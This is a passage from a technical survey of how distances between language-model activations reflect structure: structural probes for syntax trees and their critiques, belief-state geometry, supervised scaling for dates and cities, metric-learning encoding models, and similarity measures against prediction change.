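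If the subspace matches the second set better than the full space does, the discarded directions mostly held variation specific to one context. In the two-sphere simulation, the full-space squared distances of two independently noisy copies of the points would have a correlation of only 0.04. The correlation would rise to 0.18 if one copy's distances were measured only within its true signal space. The researcher still has to decide which variation counts as noise, and does so by choosing what to change between the two recordings.

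### What to report with a score

- The layer, token position and prompt, the number of inputs, and whether several came from the same text.
- The distance and the score, and any rescaling or removal of coordinates.
- How the researcher fitted the subspace, its number of dimensions, and confirmation that the score comes from held-out inputs.
- The scores of random subspaces and top principal components with the same number of dimensions, and of shuffled labels if the subspace is supervised.
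- The difference from each baseline, with an interval from resampling inputs and not just a z-score or p-value.
- How many layers, dimensions and prompts the researcher tried before choosing the ones reported.
- How well the full-space distances agree with themselves when irrelevant features of the inputs change.

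## Can a subspace be trained to reproduce distances in a syntax tree?

Hewitt and Manning showed that a linear subspace of BERT or ELMo activations can be trained to approximately reproduce distances in a syntax tree. Researchers have since disputed how much of the match reflects grammar rather than word order, word meaning or the fitting method.

### Distances in a parse tree

A dependency parse links each word in a sentence to the word it depends on, except the root, which is usually the main verb. In "The cat she fed slept", the root is "slept". "Cat" depends on "slept". "The" and "fed" depend on "cat", and "she" depends on "fed", which makes four links among the five words.

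The path length between two words is the number of links between them in the tree. "Cat" and "slept" are three words apart in the sentence but one link apart in the tree. "Fed" and "slept" are next to each other in the sentence but two links apart, because the path goes through "cat". Two words share a link exactly when their path length is 1, so a subspace that reproduced every path length could be used to recover the whole tree except the direction of each link.

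### The structural probe

Hewitt and Manning's method, the structural probe, leaves the language model unchanged and learns a single matrix B. It has k rows, and as many columns as an activation has numbers. For two words in the same sentence with activations hᵢ and hⱼ, the predicted path length is

‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖².

Gradient descent adjusts B to minimise the total error over all the training sentences,

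Σ (1/n²) Σ |tᵢⱼ − ‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖²|,

where tᵢⱼ is the true path length and n is the number of words in the sentence. The inner sum covers all pairs of words in one sentence, and the outer sum covers the sentences. Dividing by n² stops long sentences from dominating, since they have many more pairs. The errors are absolute values (an L1 loss), so a few badly wrong pairs influence B less than they would if the errors were squared.

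The same B has to work for every sentence. The training sentences came from the Penn Treebank, a collection of newspaper text with parses.

*Finding Universal Grammatical Relations in Multilingual BERT* (2020) calls the subspace spanned by the rows of B the "syntactic subspace", although the predicted distances also depend on B's scaling factors.

A second matrix gives the direction of the links. It is trained separately to make the squared length of each word's transformed activation match the number of links between that word and the root. When two words are linked, the one further from the root depends on the other.

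### Why the distance is squared

Ordinary distances can't match even the five-word tree exactly. "Cat" is one link from "the", "fed" and "slept", and each of those three is two links from the others. If "the" and "fed" are 2 units apart and "cat" is 1 unit from both, "cat" must be halfway between them. It must likewise be halfway between "the" and "slept". But then "fed" and "slept" would be at the same point, although they should be 2 units apart.

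Squared distances avoid this problem. If the three links at "cat" are 1 unit long and at right angles to one another, any two of the outer words have a squared distance of 1 + 1 = 2, which matches their distance in the tree.

*Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT* (Coenen, Reif and colleagues, 2019) shows that the words of any syntax tree can be placed so that the squared distance between two words equals the number of links between them. The root goes at the origin, and each other word goes 1 unit from the word it depends on, in a direction perpendicular to all the other links. A path of m links then consists of m perpendicular steps of length 1, so by the Pythagorean theorem the squared distance between its ends is m. A tree of n words has n − 1 links, so it fits exactly in n − 1 dimensions.

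For any power below 2, there is provably some tree whose distances can't be matched exactly by Euclidean distances raised to that power. A network could approximate an arrangement in which squared distances match tree distances without coordinating the directions of different links, because random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular.

Hewitt and Manning chose the squared distance because it worked better in practice, but left open why. Taking the square root after training would not change either of the scores they used.

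### Scores for BERT, ELMo and the baselines

The first score, the undirected unlabelled attachment score (UUAS), is the percentage of links in the true syntax tree that also appear in the probe's predicted tree. The predicted tree is the minimum spanning tree, which connects all the words of a test sentence with the smallest total predicted distance.

The second score, DSpr, is a Spearman correlation. For each word, it compares the order of the predicted distances to the other words with the order of the true path lengths. Hewitt and Manning averaged these correlations over sentences of each length, then over lengths from 5 to 50 words.

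| Activations | UUAS | DSpr |
|---|---|---|
| None (each word linked to the next) | 48.9 | 0.58 |
| ELMo word vectors, no context | 26.8 | 0.44 |
| The same vectors, averaged with nearby words | 51.7 | 0.61 |
| The same vectors, after an untrained network layer | 59.8 | 0.73 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 77.0 | 0.83 |
| BERT-base, layer 7 | 79.8 | 0.85 |
| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5 | 0.86 |
| BERT-large, layer 16 | 81.7 | 0.87 |

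Linking each word to the next gets about half the links right, as in "The cat she fed slept". The untrained layer is the most informative baseline because it is the same size as a trained ELMo layer but has random weights. Training ELMo adds 17 points of UUAS to this baseline but only 0.10 of DSpr, so an untrained layer already gets most of the way to a DSpr of 0.8.

The probes did not need many dimensions. UUAS stopped improving once B had 64 or 128 rows, in models whose activations had 768 or 1,024 dimensions. For comparison, an exact fit for a 50-word sentence takes 49 dimensions. Other kinds of trees may need more dimensions. *H-Probes* (2026) looked for tree distances in the activations of language models solving tree-traversal problems, and recovery kept improving as the probe received more principal components.

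### Recovering the tree is not the same as following it

A high score shows that a linear map can recover the tree from a layer's activations, but the distances between the activations themselves may not follow the tree.

In *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025) built minimum spanning trees from activations at layer 16 of Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B and BERT-large, using either the raw distances or the distances after applying a trained probe. The probe recovered the syntactic links far more accurately. The activations therefore contained the syntax tree, but the raw distances between them mostly reflected other things.

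### A parser with the same matrix

Hall Maudslay, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser*, questioned whether researchers needed a special method for finding trees. They kept the matrix B and its distance formula but trained it with a standard loss from parsing, the perceptron loss:

(total predicted distance along the true links) − (total predicted distance along the minimum spanning tree).

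This loss is zero when the minimum spanning tree is the true tree. The distances between unlinked words don't have to be accurate, only long enough to keep false links out of the tree.

On the last layer of multilingual BERT, the parser had a higher UUAS than the structural probe in seven of nine languages, by 11.1 points in English. The structural probe had a higher DSpr in all nine.

The five-word sentence shows how this can happen. Suppose B gives linked words a squared distance of 1 and all other pairs a squared distance of 2. The minimum spanning tree then matches the syntax tree, so UUAS is 100%. But the average rank correlation is only about 0.89, because words two links apart get the same distance as words three links apart. The correlation would usually be lower in longer sentences, which have a wider range of path lengths.

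Hall Maudslay and colleagues then replaced each method's predicted distances with path lengths in its predicted tree and recomputed DSpr. The average difference between the methods shrank to 0.0006, with the parser scoring higher. They tentatively recommended UUAS, partly because parsing researchers already understand it well, and argued that anyone who introduces a new score should have to justify it.

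Hewitt and Manning had already acknowledged that other probes would parse better. They were testing a stricter hypothesis, that one distance on the activation space encodes the path length between every pair of words. DSpr is more relevant to that hypothesis than UUAS, which depends mainly on which distances are shortest, or the recomputed DSpr, which uses the subspace's distances only to build a tree. The parser is the better tool for a researcher who only wants to know whether the links are recoverable.

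### Does the probe rely on word meaning?

A probe could find many links between words without any information about grammar. If a sentence contains "dog", "bone" and "chewed", their meanings alone suggest how they fit together. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021), in *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, tested this with sentences like those in Lewis Carroll's poem "Jabberwocky", which are grammatical but full of invented words. They replaced many of the nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs in English test sentences with pronounceable nonsense words that had the right endings, which left the parse trees unchanged.

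Both kinds of probe were trained on normal sentences, using the large versions of BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa. On the nonsense sentences, the parser's unlabeled undirected attachment score (UUAS) fell by an average of 15.4 points. For BERT, it was still 20.4 points above a baseline that used only word vectors and positions.

The structural probe did worse. The best simple baseline for DSpr ignored the words and predicted a tree from the most common links in sentences of the same length. BERT's lead over this baseline fell from 0.078 to 0.037, and RoBERTa's fell from 0.074 to 0.017. GPT-2 scored 0.580, slightly below the 0.584 scored by a baseline that links each word to the next.

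These results show that the probes used word meaning, but not that the models lack syntax. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell point out that the probes may be at fault, since they were trained on normal sentences, where meaning is a useful clue. A fairer test would also train the probes on nonsense sentences, but that would have required more invented words than were available.

The strong baselines are a separate problem. A five-word sentence has only 125 possible trees if the links have no labels or directions, and some are much more common than others, so a probe can do fairly well by favouring the common ones.

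### Could the probe memorise the trees?

A full-size B for BERT-large has about a million parameters, so it might memorise its training trees. Limisiewicz and Mareček tested this by training probes on randomly generated trees unrelated to the sentences. They scored these probes on the training sentences, because any success there must come from memorisation or from properties that all trees share.

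They did the same with their orthogonal probe, which learns B's rotation and scaling factors separately, with a penalty that keeps the first step close to a pure rotation. These are the rank correlations for BERT-large:

| Target | Ordinary probe | Orthogonal probe |
|---|---|---|
| Path lengths in real parse trees (new sentences) | 0.843 | 0.842 |
| Path lengths in random trees (training sentences) | 0.242 | 0.220 |
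| Depths in random trees (training sentences) | 0.206 | 0.136 |

Memorisation therefore can't explain most of the score on real trees. Even the 0.242 may overstate the effect of memorisation, because Limisiewicz and Mareček suspect that the probes learned some general facts about trees. For example, two words linked to the same third word must be two links apart.

Separating rotation from scaling also makes it easier to count the dimensions that a probe uses. Most of the scaling factors fell to almost zero during training. For path lengths in parse trees, 189 of the 1,024 dimensions remained, and removing the others left the correlation at 0.842. An additional penalty on the scaling factors reduced the number of dimensions to 76, with a correlation of 0.835, and a stronger penalty reduced it to 21, with a correlation of 0.784.

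They also trained one rotation jointly for several targets, including a hierarchy of word meanings that places "dog" under "animal", for example. The dimensions used for parse trees did not overlap with those used for the meaning hierarchy. This suggests that syntax and word meaning are partly separate in BERT-large, although a hierarchy of categories covers only some of the clues that a probe could take from meaning.

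### Which links does the probe miss?

An average score can hide large differences in accuracy between links. Diego-Simón and colleagues found that probes were less accurate for links between words further apart in the sentence and for links deeper in the tree. For links ten steps from the root, the probes were no better than the raw activations.

They then generated 80,000 sentences to separate these influences. They varied the number of adverbs between subject and verb in simple sentences such as "The mouse quickly and silently moves". A distance of three words lowered accuracy on the subject-verb link by about 40 percentage points.

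The Polar Probe is a variant of the structural probe that also uses the angle between words to encode the type and direction of each link. In sentences like "The mouse by the cat moves", it often linked "moves" to "cat" as well as to "mouse".

The predictability of each word made little difference. Diego-Simón and colleagues take this to suggest that the probes should work better on nonsense than on long or deep links. However, an unlikely real word still has a meaning, so this result doesn't contradict the Jabberwocky experiment.

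The probe's errors on links between distant words have several possible explanations. Most links in the training text join adjacent words, so the probe may learn to favour short links. The model may also not represent the distant links accurately, or it may encode them in a form that no linear map can extract. This last possibility motivates variants such as the one in *A Non-Linear Structural Probe* (2021).

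*Representation of syntax in LLMs* (Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) measured recovery separately for 42 types of link in five models, from GPT-2 to the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J. Fixed expressions and passive auxiliaries, such as "was" in "was eaten", were among the easiest to recover. The hardest included links between clauses, such as the one between "burned" and "forgot" in "the cookies burned because I forgot them".

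Distance was again important, but so was the variety of the words at the head of the link, meaning the word that the other one depends on. Vigneaux and colleagues measured this variety with a form of entropy that treats similar words as partly the same:

H = −Σ p(x) log₂ [Σ Z(x, y) p(y)].

p(x) is how often the word x is the head of that type of link, and Z(x, y) is the cosine similarity between the vectors for x and y, with negative values set to 0. The outer sum is over every head x, and the inner sum is over every head y. H is close to 0 if all the heads are near-synonyms and equals ordinary entropy if they are completely dissimilar.

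In BERT-base, three quantities together explained 74% of the variation in recovery between types of link: this entropy, the average log distance between linked words, and the spread of that log distance. With the two distance measures held fixed, each additional bit of entropy was associated with a drop in recovery of about 8 percentage points.

The entropy result, like the Jabberwocky experiment, indicates that the probe's distances depend partly on vocabulary. A fully abstract encoding of grammar would not depend on which words fill each role. The entropy result doesn't show whether the dependence comes from the model or from how the probe learned.

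### Probe distances also reflect more than path length

Some departures from the true path lengths are systematic. Coenen and colleagues averaged the squared distance between linked words in BERT-large for each type of syntactic link. The averages ranged from about 1.2 to 2.5, although the true path length was always 1.

Chen and Chin (2026), in *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies*, examined one such difference in 13 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. Universal Dependencies is the standard scheme that supplied the parse trees for training their probes. They compared questions of three kinds:

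- "What did she see him eat?"
- "What did she expect him to eat?"
- "What did she think he ate?"

The second subject ("him" or "he") and its verb are one link apart in all three. At most layers of every model, the probe put them further apart in the second question than in the first, and closer together in the third. The predicted distances were about 2 to 3, and the differences between them were typically 0.1 to 0.3.

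The extra word "to" could explain the longer distance in the second question, but not the shorter distance in the third. The choice of main verb doesn't explain the pattern either, since "What did she expect he ate?" also gave a shorter distance than "What did she expect him to eat?" in all 13 models.

Another possible explanation is that the subject and verb in "he ate" have matching forms. To test this, Chen and Chin left the text unchanged and replaced only the main verb's activation, for example replacing the activation for "expect" with the one for "think". In 10 of the 13 models, swaps both ways changed the distance between the second subject and its verb in the expected direction. In the other three, only one of the two swaps did.

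Chen and Chin favour one possible explanation from Chomsky's phase theory, in which grammar builds sentences in self-contained stages and words completed in the same stage are more closely bound. Whether or not it is right, the experiment shows that a subspace trained only on path lengths also carries other information about the sentence. Some of the measured error in reproducing path lengths may therefore reflect real structure in the model.

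### Do better scores go with better grammar?

If probes measure the syntax that a model uses, models with higher probe scores should make fewer grammatical mistakes. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (Agarwal, Jian and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 32 models with up to 8 billion parameters. It measured how often each model gave a grammatical sentence a higher probability than a nearly identical ungrammatical one.

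Across the models, UUAS from the structural probe explained only about 5% of the variation in this accuracy, and the relationship was not statistically significant. The orthogonal probe did no better. There was a significant relationship for only one of 13 grammatical phenomena, the agreement of words like "himself" with their antecedents. That relationship may be spurious, because a control probe trained on distances between word meanings also correlated with part of the same test.

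The models' UUAS scores were fairly close together, which makes any relationship harder to detect, but a comparison within each model gave little more evidence of one. For some of the hardest sentence pairs, Agarwal and colleagues checked whether the probe had found the link that mattered, such as the one between a subject and its verb, and whether the model preferred the grammatical sentence. The probe and the model both succeeded or both failed in only 40% to 60% of cases.

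## Can the same method test whether a model represents dates, places or beliefs as a shape?

Target distances can also come from things other than parse trees. Dates have distances around a circle, cities have distances across a globe, and states of uncertainty have distances if each one is a list of probabilities. Researchers have fitted linear maps to all three, much as Hewitt and Manning did for parse trees. The maps often fit well, but a good fit can be weak evidence for one particular shape.

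### Belief states

A hidden Markov model generates a sequence by moving among hidden states and emitting a token at each move. An observer who sees only the tokens has to infer the current state. The observer's belief state is the list of probabilities for the hidden states, given the tokens so far.

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, use the example of a process that endlessly repeats 0, then 1, then a random bit. It has three hidden states, one for each position in the pattern, and at first the observer considers them equally likely. Suppose the first token is 1. It must be either the fixed 1 or a random bit that happened to be 1, and the fixed 1 is twice as likely. The observer therefore gives a probability of 2/3 to a random bit coming next and 1/3 to the fixed 0. In general, after token x the belief state η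 becomes

η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**),

where T⁽ˣ⁾ holds the probability of emitting x while moving from each state to each other state. The denominator, in which **1** is a column of ones, makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

With three hidden states, every belief state is a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty about one hidden state. Two points can be far apart and still give the same prediction for the next token. After "1, 0", the next token is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the token after that has a 3/4 chance of being 1. After "0, 1", the observer knows that a random bit comes next, so the odds are again even, but the token after that is certain to be 0.

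Shai and colleagues trained small transformers, with four layers and 64 numbers per activation, on sequences from such processes. They then used least squares to fit

b ≈ Wa + c,

where a is an activation and b is the correct belief state for the same input. The subspace consists of the directions that W uses.

The belief states of Mess3, a process with three hidden states and three tokens, form a fractal within the triangle. A two-dimensional subspace of the final layer closely reproduced this fractal. The error was similar when Shai and colleagues fitted the map on 20% of the inputs and tested it on the other 80%. When they shuffled the belief states among the inputs, the fitted map sent every activation to the centre of the triangle. They repeated both checks 1,000 times. The fractal also emerged gradually during training, so the architecture alone did not produce it.

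### The distance test

The second process, RRXOR, emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. It has 36 belief states, many of which give the same prediction for the next token. Shai and colleagues could not recover these states from any single layer and succeeded only after concatenating the activations of all the layers. The final layer only has to supply the next token's probabilities, so distinctions that matter only for later tokens can disappear before that layer.

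For every pair of belief states, they compared the distance in the fitted subspace with two other distances. The distance between the belief states themselves gave an R² of 0.95, and the distance between the next-token probabilities gave 0.31. (R² is the share of the variation in one list of distances that the other explains.)

This comparison favors the belief states, because the subspace was fitted to them. If the fit had been perfect, the first R² would have been 1, and the second would have measured only how well the two targets agree with each other. The 0.31 therefore reflects RRXOR more than the transformer. In Mess3, where the two targets largely agree, distances in the subspace tracked both. The more informative result is that the activations linearly encode distinctions that predicting the next token does not require.

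The shuffling and the 20% split checks used Mess3. Overfitting is a bigger risk with RRXOR because it allows only about 1,000 different inputs of up to ten tokens, the maximum length these transformers accept. The joined list has at least 256 numbers per input, and 256 unrelated numbers would explain about a quarter of the variance by chance. Overfitting may have improved the fit, but it cannot explain most of it.

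Shai and colleagues mention a transformer with hand-picked weights that predicts RRXOR perfectly without representing the belief states linearly, so a linear encoding was not inevitable either.

### From toy processes to text

Later work found the same geometry in other settings. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) notes that it appears in linear form in recurrent networks. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) ran five independent processes side by side and turned each combination of their outputs into a single token. A joint belief state for all five processes varies in 242 dimensions, while five separate belief states need only 10. Linear regression recovered all five belief states from the trained transformer, in nearly perpendicular subspaces, and 11 dimensions accounted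 for 95% of the variance.

In these small networks, the belief states account for almost all of the layer's geometry. A network trained on ordinary text has much else to represent. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) studies an intermediate case. Jerpelea used the language model Gemma-2-2B to generate 400,000 short texts while pushing its activations along one of eight unrelated directions. The active direction changed about every 20 tokens, always to one of its two neighbours in a circular order. Jerpelea then trained a small transformer from scratch on the texts.

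A regression from this transformer's activations to the correct beliefs about the active direction had an R² of 0.49. The R² was 0.41 on the same test texts for a second transformer, which was trained on texts where the direction could jump to any of the other seven. Most of the fit therefore came from recognising the directions, and at most a small part came from learning the ring.

Jerpelea also asked whether the eight states themselves formed a ring, separately from whether the transformer tracks beliefs about them. The average activations for the states formed a ring, in the right order, in the top two principal components, but it disappeared from those components when Jerpelea used only tokens from before the first change in each text. The ring could have been an artefact, because activations just after a change may still carry traces of the previous state. That state is always a neighbour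 on the ring, so the traces would move neighbouring averages closer together.

It was still there in another plane. Jerpelea fitted

μᵢ ≈ u cos(2πi/8) + v sin(2πi/8),

where μᵢ is the average activation for state i, and u and v are the two directions to find. The plane explained 38% of the variance among the averages. Of the 2,520 possible orders of eight states around a ring, the true one fitted best. In the second transformer, and in a third trained on unaltered text, it ranked near the middle. The advantage is modest, because such a plane explains 2/7 of the variance, or 29%, on average over all the orders. The method thus found a ring that principal components missed, but the ring was a minor part of how the states were arranged.

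There is less evidence from ordinary pretrained models. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) describes curved surfaces that encode language models' estimates of the mean and spread of a series of numbers, but it covers only numerical inputs. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) searched Gemma-2-9B for triangles and their higher-dimensional equivalents, and found 13 candidates. Features can span a triangle without representing beliefs, so the study also tested whether an activation's position within the shape was more predictive than any single feature. Three candidates clearly passed this test near the corners and four in the interior, which the study calls preliminary evidence.

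### Dates, seasons and cities

Belief states come with coordinates. For most concepts, a researcher has only a guess about the shape, and several guesses may be plausible. Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2025), in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, developed a way to compare them. Each input gets a label y, such as a date written as a fraction of the year, and each candidate shape gets a formula d for the distance between two labels. Supervised multidimensional scaling then looks for a linear map W that minimises

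Σ(‖W(xᵢ − xⱼ)‖² − d(yᵢ, yⱼ)²)²,

where xᵢ and xⱼ are activations and the sum covers all pairs. For a circle, the formula is

d = 2 sin(π · min(δ, 1 − δ)), with δ = |yᵢ − yⱼ|.

This is the chord, the straight-line distance between two points on a circle of radius 1. The chord is 2 for dates half a year apart and 1.41 for dates three months apart. The first and last days of the year have labels 0 and 1, so their chord is 0, whereas they would be the furthest apart if the target were a straight line.

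Minimising this loss directly is slow, so Tiblias and colleagues approximate it in two steps. Classical multidimensional scaling first converts the target distances into coordinates, which lie on a circle if the circle formula is used. Ridge regression then predicts these coordinates from the activations. This regression is much like the one for belief states, except that the researcher chooses the shape. The score is the stress on held-out inputs, with the target distances as the reference, so 0 would be a perfect fit.

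Each prompt described three people in sentences such as "Anna took a bus on the 16th of January" and ended with an unfinished sentence, such as "The first person that took a bus was". The label was the date given for the correct person. Tiblias and colleagues compared seven shapes at every layer of three models with 2 to 3 billion parameters, and also tested larger Llama models. Each map had three dimensions.

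A circle fitted dates best at the last token of the prompt. When the same kind of sentences ended by asking who had done something in a particular season, separate clusters fitted best, so the arrangement depended on the question as well as on the dates. Durations fitted a line with logarithmic spacing.

For cities, the best-fitting target in all three models was a sphere, with distances measured straight through the globe. In Llama-3.2-3B, its stress was 0.10, compared with 0.12 for the runner-up, which measured distances along the Earth's surface. The runner-up was at a disadvantage because no arrangement of points in ordinary space reproduces all surface distances exactly. The sphere also fit better than a flat map, which doesn't have that disadvantage.

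### How clearly does one shape win?

These are the approximate stress values for five of the seven shapes in Llama-3.2-3B. Distance on the discrete circle is the number of steps around the edge instead of the length of the chord.

| Target shape | Dates | Seasons |
|---|---|---|
| Circle | 0.104 | 0.0015 |
| Discrete circle | 0.110 | 0.054 |
| Semicircle | 0.117 | 0.0014 |
| Straight line | 0.157 | 0.0018 |
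| Clusters | 0.630 | 0.0011 |

For dates, the circle is clearly better than the line but only slightly better than the semicircle. The clusters could not have done well, because 365 dates cannot all be the same distance apart in three dimensions.

For seasons, four of the five shapes fit almost perfectly. Once a linear map can separate four groups, it can usually place them at any four points in three dimensions, whether those points form a line, a circle or a pyramid. The low stress therefore shows that the seasons are linearly separable, but it is very little evidence of how the model arranges them. The discrete circle does worse because it requires neighbouring seasons to be 1 apart and opposite seasons 2 apart, which no four points in ordinary space can satisfy. Even perfectly separated seasons would give it a stress of about 0.057. With only two groups, warm months and cold months, six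 of the seven shapes had identical scores.

Tiblias and colleagues caution that rival shapes often score close together. On most tasks, cross-validation could not separate the best shape from the next two or three. When they drew 500 bootstrap samples, the best shape was significantly ahead on every task except the one with warm and cold months. But if each sample counts as a separate observation, a researcher can make any consistent gap significant, however small, by drawing enough samples. Tiblias and colleagues also suggest that a model may hold several valid geometries at once, in which case no single shape would be the right one.

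Shuffling the labels tests whether the map finds any structure at all. For dates in Qwen2.5-3B, shuffling raised the stress of the circle from about 0.05 to 0.43. For times of day in the same model, it raised the stress only from 0.35 to 0.38, so although the circle ranked first on that task, it fit the real labels barely better than meaningless ones. There was a clear circle earlier in the prompt, at the token for the time itself.

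### Does the model use the shape?

Tiblias and colleagues tested whether Llama-3.2-3B uses the subspaces by adding random noise to the first layer's activation at the date or time token. They used the three tasks where accuracy was highest. Larger noise inside the fitted subspace lowered accuracy more, even when the subspace had only two dimensions. Noise in random subspaces with fewer than 100 dimensions had no detectable effect.

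This is good evidence that the subspace carries information the model needs. It does not show that the circular arrangement matters, because noise would also do harm if the subspace stored the dates in some other pattern. The effect was weaker at later layers, perhaps because the information had spread to other tokens by then.

Three Llama models that performed above chance tended to be more accurate on tasks where the best shape fitted well (Spearman's rho = 0.51, p = 0.017). Across the three main models, only one of which is a Llama, rho was −0.03. Stress is also not comparable between tasks, since four seasons are much easier to fit than 365 dates. Part of the correlation among the Llama models may therefore reflect differences between tasks and not how well a model organises its activations.

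### Predicting the whole layer's distances

All these methods search the activations for a subspace that matches a target. Metric-learning encoding models instead take the full layer's distances as the target and learn which input features predict them.

The researcher describes each sentence by a list of features, such as tense and whether the subject is singular. For two sentences, the vector f records which features differ, with 1 for a difference and 0 for a match. The predicted distance between their activations is

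√(fᵀWf),

where W is now a small table of weights for the features and their interactions. It has no connection to directions in the activation space. Suppose the subject's number has a weight of 4, tense has a weight of 1 and there are no interactions. Two sentences that differ only in tense then have a predicted distance of 1. The distance is 2 if they differ only in number, and √5, or 2.24, if they differ in both.

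In *What Makes Two Language Models Think Alike?*, Jalouzot, Pallier and colleagues (2026) choose W to maximise Spearman's rho between the predicted and real distances. Gradient descent cannot optimise exact ranks because they change in jumps, so the team uses a smooth approximation during training. To measure how important a feature is, they shuffle its differences among the held-out pairs and record how far rho falls.

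They applied this to 43 language models, using about 7,700 artificial sentences with 12 features, and took the activation at each sentence's full stop. On held-out sentences, rho was about 0.2 in the early and late layers and 0.5 to 0.7 in the middle ones. Even a rho of 0.7 leaves about half of the variation in the ranks unexplained, although the features covered most of what the researchers chose to vary. They had also tried joining the activations of all the tokens in a sentence, but the distances then mostly reflected which words the sentence contained.

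An earlier study of BERT shows how this differs from asking whether a feature is recoverable. *Metric-Learning Encoding Models Identify Processing Profiles of Linguistic Features in BERT's Representations* (Jalouzot, Sobczyk and colleagues, 2025) looked at where a relative clause attaches. The clause interrupts the main clause in "The dog that chased the cat slept" and comes at the end in "The dog chased the cat that slept". A linear classifier could tell the two types apart almost perfectly at every layer, but the feature's importance for the distances was negligible in the early layers and rose more than a thousandfold at layer 5.

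A calculation shows how both results can hold. Suppose a layer has 1,000 independent directions, each with a standard deviation of 1, and a yes-or-no feature separates the inputs into two equal groups 6 units apart along one of them. A classifier that uses this direction is right 99.9% of the time. But whether two inputs differ in the feature has a correlation of only about 0.20 with their squared distance, because the other 999 directions also contribute to every distance. If one of those other directions had a standard deviation of 10, the correlation would fall to about 0.06, while the classifier would be just as accurate.

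Belief-state regression or supervised multidimensional scaling could find the feature in either version of this layer, so both suit a researcher who wants to know whether the activations contain a shape at all, even one that accounts for little of the variance. A metric-learning encoding model would give the feature low importance, especially in the second version. It is more useful for learning what makes inputs near or far apart in the layer as a whole.

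Importance also depends on the sentences used. If every sentence were in the past tense, tense would have no importance in any layer. A feature missing from the researcher's list gets no importance score, even if it dominates the real distances. Jalouzot, Pallier and colleagues warn that a small, localised mechanism could compute a feature perfectly while barely affecting the layer's distances, so low importance does not mean that the model does not use the feature.

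## Do preserved distances show what matters for the model's predictions?

Several studies have compared distances between activations directly with a network's predictions or with other measures of what it can do. Distances can fail to match differences in predictions even at the last layer, where a single linear map turns the activation into logits.

### Similarity scores that miss a loss of function

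Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, argued that a similarity measure should be sensitive to changes that affect what a network can do, and only to those. To test this, they deleted the principal components of BERT-base's last layer one by one, starting with the smallest. At various stages, they trained linear classifiers to recognise a sentence's sentiment from the remaining components. With all the components, the classifier was 80% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing.

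A measure counted as detecting the damage once it placed the reduced layer further from the original than the same layer of a BERT trained from different random starting weights.

| Measure | Components deleted before detection | Classifier accuracy by then |
|---|---|---|
| Projection-weighted CCA | about 55% | 75% |
| Orthogonal Procrustes | about 85% | 70% |
| Linear CKA | 97% | 63% |

Linear CKA was the slowest to react because it gives small components so little weight. The orthogonal Procrustes distance rotates one set of activations to fit the other as closely as possible and measures the remaining mismatch. Between a layer and its own leading components, this distance is √(2 − 2√v), where v is the variance explained. It therefore depends on the variances themselves, while linear CKA depends on their squares.

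Projection-weighted CCA finds linear combinations of the two sets of activations that correlate with each other. It reacted first here but was too sensitive in another test, where it gave a larger distance between the seventh layers of two BERTs with different starting weights than between the seventh layer and any other layer of the same BERT.

The threshold in the table is demanding, since two separately trained networks can differ a lot. Ding and colleagues therefore also computed the rank correlation between each measure and the loss of accuracy, using ten BERTs with 14 levels of deletion each. Linear CKA again had the lowest correlation, at 0.75, compared with 0.86 for Procrustes and 0.87 for projection-weighted CCA. But when the activations came from different layers, linear CKA had the highest correlation. No measure was much use for predicting how well fine-tuned models would perform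 on unusual test sentences about antonyms or numbers, as every correlation was below 0.25.

The opposite error also occurs. Klabunde and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers altered several layers of a network until linear CKA reached values they had chosen in advance, while the network's function barely changed.

### Do a layer's distances line up with the unembedding?

Subspace PGA, which Xu introduced in May 2026, tests whether a layer's distances align more closely with the subspace that the unembedding uses to produce predictions than with random subspaces of the same size. The test covered seven Pythia models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and three models from other families. Distances in intermediate layers aligned more closely with the unembedding's subspace, and the z-scores peaked at 9 to 24, as mentioned earlier.

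The models with at most 1,024 numbers per activation, which include the three smallest Pythia models, gradually lost this alignment in their late layers during training, while those with 2,048 or more kept it. Xu traced the loss to a few dominant directions that turned away from the unembedding's subspace, and removing them restored the alignment.

The small models kept getting better at predicting text while their alignment fell, so a low alignment score doesn't mean that a layer has lost the information needed for prediction. That information can remain in directions that contribute little to the distances, just as one very large coordinate can outweigh hundreds of others.

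In the abstract of the May paper, Xu wrote that "distances, not activations, carry meaning". In November 2026, Xu replaced the paper with one that has a new title and addresses a different question. In the new version, Xu warns that comparing activations by distance can miss differences that change the model's prediction.

### Logit distance and prediction change

Do changes to the last activation that move the logits less also change the prediction less? To answer this, we need to measure how far each change moves the logits and how much it changes the prediction.

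A model turns its logits ℓ into probabilities with the softmax function, which makes each token's probability proportional to e raised to the power of its logit. Adding the same amount to every logit changes no probability, so Xu first subtracts the average over the vocabulary. If δℓ is the resulting change in the logits, the *logit distance* is

D = ‖δℓ‖²,

the squared Euclidean distance between the old logits and the new ones. The *prediction change* is

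K = Σ pₜ ln(pₜ / p′ₜ),

where pₜ is the probability of token t before the change and p′ₜ is its probability afterwards. This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 if the prediction stays the same.

For small changes, K is close to the *Fisher term* F, which is half the variance of the logit changes when each token counts in proportion to its probability. Both D and F can then be written as sums over pairs of tokens:

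D = (1/V) Σ (δℓₜ − δℓₛ)²

2F = Σ pₜpₛ (δℓₜ − δℓₛ)²

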